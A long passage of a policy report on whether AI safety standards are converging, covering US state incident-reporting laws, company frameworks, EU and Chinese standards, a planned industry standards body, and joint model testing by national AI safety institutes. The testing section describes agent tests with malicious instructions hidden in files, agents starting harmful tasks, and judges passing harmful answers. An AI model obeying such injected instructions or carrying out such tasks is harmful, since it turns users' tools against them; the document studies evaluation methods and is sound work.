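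A developer could meet all the deadlines by using the shortest one for each kind of incident. The authorities would still receive different sets of reports, and California's annual totals, due from January 2027, would leave out incidents that Europe counts.

### When a federal rule can replace a state one

None of these regimes accepts compliance with foreign rules in place of its own. SB 53 has a narrower provision that accepts compliance with federal rules on reporting incidents, and New York copied it with one change.

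California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to deal with catastrophic risk. The document's requirements for reporting incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. Once a developer declares that it will follow the federal document, it satisfies California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones, and breaking the federal ones counts as breaking California law. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and the state must cancel the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

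This is close to an equivalence decision, but the state can enforce it. Even if the federal guidance is voluntary, a developer that chose to report under it could face a state penalty for failing to follow it. The arrangement covers only incident reporting, so the developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports under California's rules.

California and New York use the same words to decide which federal rules they can accept, but their different deadlines for reporting incidents could lead them to opposite answers. If Congress required developers to report incidents within ten days, California could accept that rule because it is stricter than the state's own 15-day deadline. New York would have difficulty calling it equivalent to its 72-hour deadline.

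New York added a requirement that a developer using a federal rule send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the report to the federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so it could accept a federal system and then depend on federal officials to tell it about incidents.

Executive Order 14409 alone could not qualify in either state, because it does not require incident reporting. The European code could not qualify because it is not a federal document. Under the code's preamble, signatories may be able to rely on international standards where they cover its provisions, but the preamble does not mention accepting compliance with another country's law.

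### Company frameworks

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025. Most of these frameworks set levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger protection. The state laws now build on them. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer chooses most of the promises that the state can enforce, which gives it a reason to word them cautiously and promise less.

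The frameworks often use similar words for different levels of danger. In 2025, OpenAI's framework rated a model "High" for biological and chemical risk if it gave a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's comparable level applied to a model that significantly helped people with a basic technical background to create or obtain biological or chemical weapons and deploy them. Meta reserved its top level, "Critical", for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

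Suppose researchers ask novices to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a weapon. With the tools of 2021, 2% succeed. With the tools anyone can get today, 9% succeed, and with a new model, 10% do. The model has raised the success rate by eight percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but by only one compared with today's. A company using the first baseline could decide that the model needed stronger safeguards, while a company using the second could release it as almost harmless. Both would say they based their decision on the "uplift" they had measured.

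The second baseline moves whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model. Homewood and colleagues point out that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. This makes some sense, because withholding a capability does little good once it is freely available. But if every company reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

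In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched companies' public documents for passages that matched the safety measures in the code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies, which suggests that the code's drafters used ideas already familiar to the industry. As with the crosswalks, matching passages do not guarantee that the companies' practices are the same.

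In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research group, published a second study. It scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored only 52%, partly because hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept. The scores depend on the researchers' choice of criteria and on how much each company wrote down, and companies have revised their frameworks since.

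Shared vocabulary can also hide differences within the law. For reporting, SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, but in the part of the law that protects employees who raise concerns, damage to property is enough. Both state laws require "internal governance practices" without saying what these should be. The European code names four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. Even these responsibilities needed explanation, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal analysis and a checklist.

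### California's auditors and their missing standard

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The first requires the state to set up a public register of auditors by January 2029, according to the legislature's summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, nobody may sell or carry out the audits the law covers without registering. Auditors must give each client a signed statement that they followed the law's requirements, and members of the public can report misconduct.

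The rules on auditor independence became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit, and from auditing a company if a financial or employment link could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditing and the industry.

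The second law, SB 813, gives the state until January 2028 to set up a process for selecting "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The California State Senate describes the scheme as voluntary. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), under an early version, courts hearing injury lawsuits would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final law dropped that presumption, so developers have less reason to take part.

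Neither law contains a safety standard, so Gadinis's complaint that auditors have no written standard to check against still applies. An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have had a state commission write a minimum standard based on California's legal requirements and an advanced standard based on best practice. The final law replaced the commission with working groups that help identify standards and report to the legislature.

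For now, the most obvious standard for an auditor to use is the developer's own framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company followed its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A developer whose framework allowed a dangerous release could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review. Reviews also vary in depth. In the most basic kind they describe, the company announces only that a review took place, while in the most thorough, reviewers examine technical systems as well as documents, and the company publishes a summary of the findings. Two developers could therefore both advertise an independent review when one was much more thorough than the other.

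Brundage and colleagues add that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information, usually through private contracts. California's register would let a customer look up the auditor, but it would not show whether the developer had narrowed the scope of the audit.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The first such audits may well take place before anyone has agreed on a standard. The verification organisations must show expertise in identifying the metrics and methods on which they base their assessments, so each could choose its own. Unless the working groups settle on common ones, a developer could compare how several organisations would test its model before hiring one. The standards body that the leading AI companies are planning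 might supply a common standard, but the companies being audited would then have helped to write it.

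## What the AI standard-setters have done since 2023

Comparing the texts of the standards shows how similar they are today, but not whether they are converging. The standard-setters' decisions since 2023 are better evidence of that. Some have produced common text, others have made it easier for one country to rely on checks done under another's standards, and several have moved the standards apart.

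### Europe's request and two missed deadlines

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. The AI Act was then only a proposal, as the Commission recorded in the request that later replaced this one, so their joint committee, JTC 21, had to start drafting before it knew the law's final wording. The dates below come mainly from *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

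| Date | Decision or event | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards by April 2025 | Common text within Europe |
| By early 2026 | Commission rules ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 | Apart from ISO |
| June 2025 | Commission updates the request after the first deadline passes and sets a new one, August 2025 | None |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC, having missed the second deadline, shorten their procedure | Faster common text within Europe |
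| May 2026 | Parliament and Council postpone the high-risk rules | None |
| October 2026 | Commission cites EN 18286 | Common text within Europe |

The European Commission had good reason to expect the first delay. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

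Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist who has followed the work closely, gives several reasons for the delay. JTC 21 had a tight schedule and limited resources, and few European standards committees have brought together so many people with such different interests. The Act also calls for standards on subjects where, according to Smith, there is no established method. A committee on car brakes can start from how engineers already test brakes, but JTC 21 sometimes had to develop the method as well as agree on it.

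Late standards are common in the EU. Smith mentions a revision of the European cement standard that has been under way for over a decade. Until 2025, makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties, so nearly all had to plan for an expensive outside assessment. AI providers also faced the prospect of having to prove compliance in more costly ways. This put pressure on the EU to speed up the standards or delay the law, and it did both.

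### Skipping the final vote

A draft European standard normally goes through two rounds of national voting. In the first, the public enquiry, national standards bodies vote and send comments, and the committee revises the text. The national bodies then vote formally on the final version. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards approved at the enquiry could skip the formal vote. They also asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

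If a standard skips the vote, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry in the next edition. Suppose a consumer group notices that a draft on accuracy would let the maker of a job-screening tool report a single average error rate, which could hide a much higher rate for older applicants. If most national bodies support the draft anyway, the published standard could still allow this until the committee revises it. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, so its review matters more when there is no vote.

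The change was controversial among the people drafting the standards. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated debates among hundreds of experts from 35 countries over working methods, participation rules and governance. He attributes them to a conflict between meeting the deadline and producing technically sound standards with broad support. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that working groups would still see each of the six drafts before the enquiry, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

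The IASB had also cut its procedure short, in October 2008, when European governments pressed it to change its rule on reclassifying bonds. JTC 21's shortcut was less drastic, because it kept the public enquiry and faced a deadline rather than a demand for a particular result. But a hurried committee has less time to align its text with international work.

### A later law and one finished standard

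On 29 May 2026, Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which delayed the start of the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Two of the stated reasons were that the standards were missing and that member states had not finished setting up their authorities.

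The postponement did not change what any standard requires. It gives JTC 21 more time to use international text, but also gives companies more time to build their procedures around ISO/IEC 42001 or their own methods. The more they invest in those procedures, the more it will cost them to switch to the European standards.

The first citation came in October, when EN 18286 gained its presumption of conformity three months after CEN and CENELEC had adopted it. Digital Policy Alert identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The standards on the other requested subjects, including risk management, data and accuracy, were still in development that month.

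Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies fail to deliver suitable standards. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. This leaves more room for text from international standards, because Commission officials writing rules for one European law would have little reason to start from an ISO document.

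By October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, and it points developers to the code of practice instead. Its first request for standards took 41 months to produce a citation. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the process took as long, the first citation would come in about June 2030. Frontier developers will therefore probably rely on the code for years, so its wording matters more than its status as a temporary substitute would suggest.

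### Who may watch the drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about secrecy in JTC 21. It wanted the public to see the committee's minutes and know who its experts worked for, and it wanted consultants to disclose their clients. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public has a right to see the finished texts. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the same openness should apply while experts are writing them.

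The Commission disagreed, arguing that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that publishing the working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, but the Commission said the platform they use shows only which national body appointed each expert. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, was not satisfied at first. In a letter of April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest also required access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

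The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November cleared the Commission of maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she also asked it to make the drafting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

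The two sides also disagreed about whether large technology companies dominate the committee, as Corporate Europe Observatory claimed. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Outsiders cannot check the figure, because the affiliations are confidential. A headcount is also weak evidence of influence. If Büthe and Mattli are right that influence depends on learning of projects early and presenting a united position, a company that pays an engineer to attend every meeting has an advantage over an academic who attends when teaching allows.

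The secrecy also limits what anyone can learn about convergence. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers with detailed questions about a draft to their national standards body, because all current projects are confidential. If JTC 21 rejects an ISO clause, the public usually sees only the European clause that replaced it.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace the regulation that governs European standard-setting. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) lists slow adaptation to fast-moving technology and doubts about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the proposal. She writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and supports the proposal. The proposal includes a Chief Standardisation Officer, new transparency requirements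 and provisions on "designated" standards organisations and common specifications. If the final law lets the Commission turn more easily to other organisations or to its own specifications, CEN and CENELEC will risk losing work when they are late. That might produce standards faster, but their links to ISO could be weaker. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so the law will probably come too late for most of the current AI drafts.

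### How ISO and the European committees share work

Although Europe rejected ISO/IEC 42001, JTC 21 still uses some of ISO's work. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN try to avoid developing the same standard twice. ISO takes the lead where technical experts already agree on how to approach a problem, and the European committee adopts the result, works alongside ISO or adds what European law requires.

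Two standards on logging, the automatic recording of what an AI system does, are the clearest case so far. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep such records. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft in spring 2026, and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, reached public enquiry at about the same time. The European standard refers to the international one for its technical basis, relates it to the Act, and includes an annex that matches its own clauses to the legal requirements. Once the Commission cites the European standard, that annex determines which duties the presumption of conformity covers.

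For the job-screening tool, the international text might cover how to record each score, the software version that produced it and the time. The European text might specify which of these records an authority needs to investigate a rejected applicant's complaint. An American company could build one logging system and sell the tool in both markets, but it would need to follow the European standard to benefit from the presumption.

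The joint work on logging is a real move towards common text, and it fits the prediction that agreement is easier when committees write new rules at the same time. By contrast, ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, before the AI Act was final, and had a different purpose from the Act's Article 17. But success on logging is weak evidence that the two sides could agree on what counts as a risk, because the Vienna Agreement gives ISO the lead where experts already agree, and because a log entry can be useful to both a company and a regulator even if they want it for different reasons.

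### What trade law requires

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety. The agreement presumes that a regulation that follows an international standard for such an aim does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Under an annex, standards bodies should also base their standards on international ones, with a similar exception.

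The EU has lost a case under this rule. It allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold in tins as "sardines". An international food standard also allowed other species to be sold under names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exported one of those species, complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have used the international standard as a basis for its labelling requirement.

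Another country would find it harder to win a similar case over EN 18286. The Commission could repeat its reasons for finding ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. The agreement also covers only goods, so it would apply to AI inside a medical device but perhaps not to an online chatbot. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses can often block the result by appealing.

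Hardly any international standards exist for frontier models. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find significant ambiguity about what standards for advanced AI should cover, which bodies should write them, and when. Trade law encourages governments to use existing international standards but does not oblige anyone to write more.

### American changes of direction

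The United States began by seeking international cooperation. In November 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST and promised a formal partnership with its new British counterpart, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. Researchers hoped such institutes would also help write standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groups for this work: the countries that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul, a group built around the United States and China, and one open to all countries.

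The Trump administration changed the institute's purpose. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI, dropping "safety", and told it to resist foreign regulation that it considered burdensome to American companies. The centre would still test models, but with a focus on national security, including the risks of foreign AI. In July the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Removing these would take the framework further from the AI Act, which treats discrimination as a central danger of high-risk AI.

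NIST's technical work, by contrast, has supported convergence. In 2025 it started a "zero drafts" project, in which its staff use public comments to write an early version of a standard and then offer it to private standards bodies. The first topics were documenting models and datasets and testing AI systems. A usable draft can save a committee months of argument over structure, and if SC 42 accepted one, American and international text would have the same source. The project can also increase American influence, because the country that writes the first draft often frames the problem for later discussion.

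A larger American effort began in June 2026. The American National Standards Institute's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write a framework for the risks of the most advanced models, including new biological and cyber threats. INCITS, the committee doing the work, also organises American participation in SC 42, so the result could become an American proposal for an international standard. It could also remain a national text alongside the European code. What the Americans do with the finished draft will be better evidence about convergence than their decision to start it.

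An initiative called Appia aims to make checks carried out in different countries easier to compare. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria for outside assessors. OpenAI hopes this will help national institutions trust each other's work, which would be a step towards recognition. Appia also addresses Aranda's complaint that standards describe good practice without explaining how to measure it. If the criteria are specific enough, assessors in Tokyo and Chicago could reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, though both could be too lenient if developers have too much influence over the criteria.

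In accounting, the FASB's staff kept working with the IASB for years while the SEC put off its decision on IFRS. NIST can likewise contribute to common standards even if the US government never requires companies to follow them. Executive Order 14409, with its classified threshold and voluntary participation, added a separate American test rather than adopting a shared one.

### China writes numbers into its standards

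China has cooperated with ISO more than its political rivalry with the United States might suggest. Its national standards body votes in SC 42, which held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. In 2024 China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, a clear move towards common text on a subject where the EU decided to write its own. A government plan from the same year called for more than 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026 and for Chinese participation in more than 20 international ones.

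China's rules for generative AI have moved in another direction. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued security requirements for companies that offer generative AI services to the public, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. TC260's document lists 31 risks. Some, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, would be familiar in Europe, but the list begins with content that violates "core socialist values", including material that the government considers a threat to the state.

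The requirements include numerical limits, which most AI standards elsewhere lack. A provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. When its staff check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. In sample tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer.

Two auditors can apply limits like these more consistently than a requirement for "suitable" measures. European standard-setters could copy the method and still reject much of what it tests for. A model might have to refuse a question about a banned political protest to pass in China, and answer it to pass in France. The scoring method would be the same, but no technical committee could settle the disagreement over what the model should do.

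Catastrophic risks offer more room for agreement. In September 2025 TC260 published the second version of its voluntary AI safety governance framework, which covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. The European code and the American state laws also cover these risks. But the White House's 2025 plan called for countering Chinese influence in international standards bodies, which makes a joint text harder to negotiate even on risks that worry both governments.

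### The companies' planned authority

The United States has no federal AI regulator, and the leading American developers are trying to fill the gap. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of offering a model in the United States.

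The White House considered a similar plan, but according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

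By late September the three companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December.

The Authority would write rules for reporting safety incidents, support outside testing of models before release, accredit auditors, and set out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The planners had not decided whether the Authority should also run tests, or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted the Authority to run tests in addition to CAISI's.

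FINRA's power comes largely from public law. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the industry. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Membership in the planned Authority would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked an audit could leave. The Authority would also have no public supervisor, and Stan notes that nobody has explained how it would enforce its standards. It would be closer to the early IASC than to FINRA, because the IASC's standards took effect only where somebody else decided to require them.

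Rivals have objected to the founders as much as to the plan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies and would benefit from lighter rules. Even so, a $5 million test would be a minor expense for a developer with $50 billion in revenue and a serious obstacle for one with $50 million. 李 reports that the planners did not expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but might assess a developer once its models crossed a capability threshold that the Authority would set.

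Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by NIST's former chief AI adviser Elham Tabassi, is more sympathetic to the FINRA model but warns about its funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, which damaged public trust in the ratings. Tabassi and her co-authors would let developers pay for shared testing equipment, but would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested" only with money from outside the industry. The IASB's long funding troubles suggest that such money is hard to find.

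The Council on Foreign Relations also expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. The Authority could reduce fragmentation among its member companies but increase it between the United States and Europe. All three founders have signed the European code, so one indication of the Authority's effect will be whether it reuses the code's definitions and reporting deadlines. If it writes different ones, its members will have to follow two systems that they agreed to.

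### What three years of conduct can predict

EN 18286 is a useful guide to how long the remaining European drafts may take. It went to public enquiry in late 2025, and its citation came about 11 months later. At that pace, the logging standard that reached enquiry in spring 2026 would be cited in spring 2027, well before the hiring rules start to apply in December 2027. A draft that enters enquiry in January 2027 would not be ready until around the start of that December, leaving companies almost no time to prepare. Missing standards might then lead to calls for another postponement. But EN 18286 is only one precedent, and standards on accuracy or data may take longer because they require more technical choices.

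The logging standards and China's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 suggest that agreement on records and company procedures will continue. The evidence so far suggests that standards for dangerous capabilities will not converge. Europe has a code, the United States has a classified test and a new committee, and three companies are planning a body of their own. The groups may still borrow from one another's drafts, as New York's legislature borrowed from California's, particularly while few companies have built systems around any of them.

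Three years is a short time to judge standard-setting. In 1976, three years after the IASC was founded, an observer would have had little reason to expect European law to require its successor's standards. In 2005, an observer could just as easily have expected, wrongly, that the United States would follow. Europe's 2002 decision to require the standards and the 2008 financial crisis each changed the outlook more than years of committee work had. A serious AI accident, a court ruling or a change of government could change the outlook for AI standards as much, and the committees' past conduct cannot be used to estimate when.

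## What fragmentation costs safety assurance

If AI standards don't converge, a developer may have to test the same model three times, for London, Washington and Singapore, and pay for each round. Companies complain about the expense, but the duplication may also harm people who rely on the tests. They may get three results that they cannot compare, or no result on the danger that worries them most, because the experts who could have tested for it were busy repeating someone else's work.

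Expense and loss of evidence do not always rise together. Three expensive tests can be worth paying for if each detects something the others miss. A cheap certificate leaves buyers worse informed if they think it proves more than it does.

### One model in three laboratories

National AI safety institutes have come closest to measuring by experiment how much fragmentation weakens the evidence for safety. Since late 2024, members of an international network of these institutes have run the same tests on the same models and compared the results. They have published three rounds, the last of which had two parts.

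| Round | Who ran the tests | Models | Languages | Tests | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | English, plus one test in 14 languages | Three public benchmarks | Scores up to 9.4 points apart on one benchmark |
| Early 2025 | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language | 85% and 74% of answers acceptable |
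| Mid-2025, fraud and data leaks | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Two unnamed models | 9 | 156 tasks per language | 46% and 23% of tasks handled safely |
| Mid-2025, hacking | UK, Australia and the EU AI Office | Two unnamed open models | Not varied | 119 tasks, ten attempts each | 57–68% solved on the easier benchmark, 8–11% on the harder |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first round, a pilot on an open model from Meta. The institutes thought two of their three benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) were probably too easy to separate good models, but they mainly wanted to learn whether three competent teams would get the same result.

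Teams from the US, the UK and Singapore initially got different scores when they tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Singapore still reported a score of 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams then shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on how long its reasoning could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which lowered the apparent error rate of the same model from 10.1% to 3.8%.

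For SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text cannot answer, the teams deliberately chose different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US asked the model to reason step by step, spent extra time improving detailed instructions, and got 82.7. Debugging could not close this gap because each score was correct for the prompt that team used.

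A gap of that size matters most near a threshold. A law might require extra safeguards once a model scores 80 on a test of a dangerous skill. If scores varied as they did on SQuAD2.0, the same model would need the safeguards under the American method but not under the British or Singaporean one. A developer free to choose its tester would choose the British one, even if all three countries had identical laws.

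### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

The nine institutes in the second round came from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how the institutes tested whether models would help with crimes, breaches of privacy and the like. Singapore ran the models, usually once, with the same settings in every language. A third model then judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked its judgements.

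The judge disagreed with people about 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages, the figure was 5% or less. Most often, a model gave a warning and then the harmful help anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one Japanese comparison, the judge accepted 40 answers that people had rejected and rejected none that people had accepted. A tester who used only that judge would have rated the model safer than people did. In Swahili, however, the judge also rejected some answers that people found acceptable.

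Human graders' judgments also varied. Four South Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. When a model repeated a password by accident, the grader working in Chinese counted this as a successful attack and the grader working in English did not. The Canadian team judged Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer worked as tests of harmful use. Clearer instructions could settle the password case, but the Canadian team's difficulty would remain as long as countries have different laws.

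### Agents and hacking tests

The same institutes then tested agents, models that can take actions with tools such as email or a payment system. All the tools in the fraud and data-leak tests were simulated. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and others that hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read.

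Two judge models disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Some agents started a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question. The human graders failed these agents for starting the task, but some judges passed them because they had not finished it.

Suppose human graders pass an AI system on 46 of 100 tasks. An automated judge passes 20 of the tasks they failed and fails five of the tasks they passed, giving a pass rate of 61%. Two testers could therefore publish 46% and 61% for the same behaviour, and a customer comparing two products that behave identically might conclude that one was much safer.

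The institutes sometimes got different figures from the same shared results. The Canadian analysis puts the larger model's pass rate in English at 57.1% and the French one puts it at 60%, perhaps because they treated unclassifiable cases differently. The Canadian team also warns against reading some high scores as signs of safety. The smaller model leaked less sensitive information in Farsi than in English, but the team suspected that the model had failed to carry out the attackers' Farsi instructions, in which case it would become less safe as its Farsi improved.

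For the hacking tests, three institutes used puzzles in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. In one set of runs, the stronger model solved 67.5% of the puzzles in the Intercode benchmark and 10.5% of those in Cybench, which uses professional-level puzzles. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else the institutes varied. Two developers could each say they had tested the same model for hacking ability and publish either number.

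Other choices had smaller or less consistent effects. Extra instructions about how to reason lowered scores on Intercode by up to 5.7 points, although the institutes found no statistically significant effect from prompts. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each task made almost no difference. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more varied, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on Intercode by about 39% but hardly affected the other's. The sensitive model is Model E in the detailed results but Model F in the summary of findings, so a tester who read only the summary would adjust the wrong one.

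The way a tester counts repeated attempts can matter even more. Each model solved about half the Intercode puzzles on some of its ten attempts but not on others. A model with a 30% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt scores 30% on average, but has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The average is more useful to a company that wants a reliable security assistant, while the chance of at least one success is more useful for judging the threat from an attacker, who can usually try again.

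Faults in the test environment, not the models, caused some of the failures. An automatic search found signs of these faults, such as missing files or lost connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A more capable model might have worked around these faults. In a test for dangerous abilities, such faults make a model look less dangerous than it is.

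These rounds may understate how much ordinary testers would differ, because the institutes planned their work together and could look at each other's code. But newer models may be less sensitive to wording than the ones they used. The results concern differences that remain after testers have agreed on what to measure, not differences between legal standards. A common standard that required only "suitable" tests would have prevented hardly any of the differences the institutes found.

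### What testers have agreed since

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its main published work in 2026 has been guidance for testers. Members completed their first guidance document in time for a July meeting in Seoul, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes.

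*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, holds that scoring should always be comparable, but that the way testers obtain answers should depend on their aim. Testers should keep prompts and settings the same to see how models respond to identical conditions, and adapt the prompts to each model to find out the most it can do. On this view, the GSM8K gap was a fault to fix, while the SQuAD2.0 gap came from choices that the teams needed to report.

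The guidance also notes that cloud companies may offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Testers can easily miss this cause of disagreement, and one who used the less precise version could find the model harmless when a version available elsewhere was not. The network advises testers to record which company supplied the model, which version they tested and every relevant setting. It also advises them to compare early results with published ones and investigate large discrepancies.

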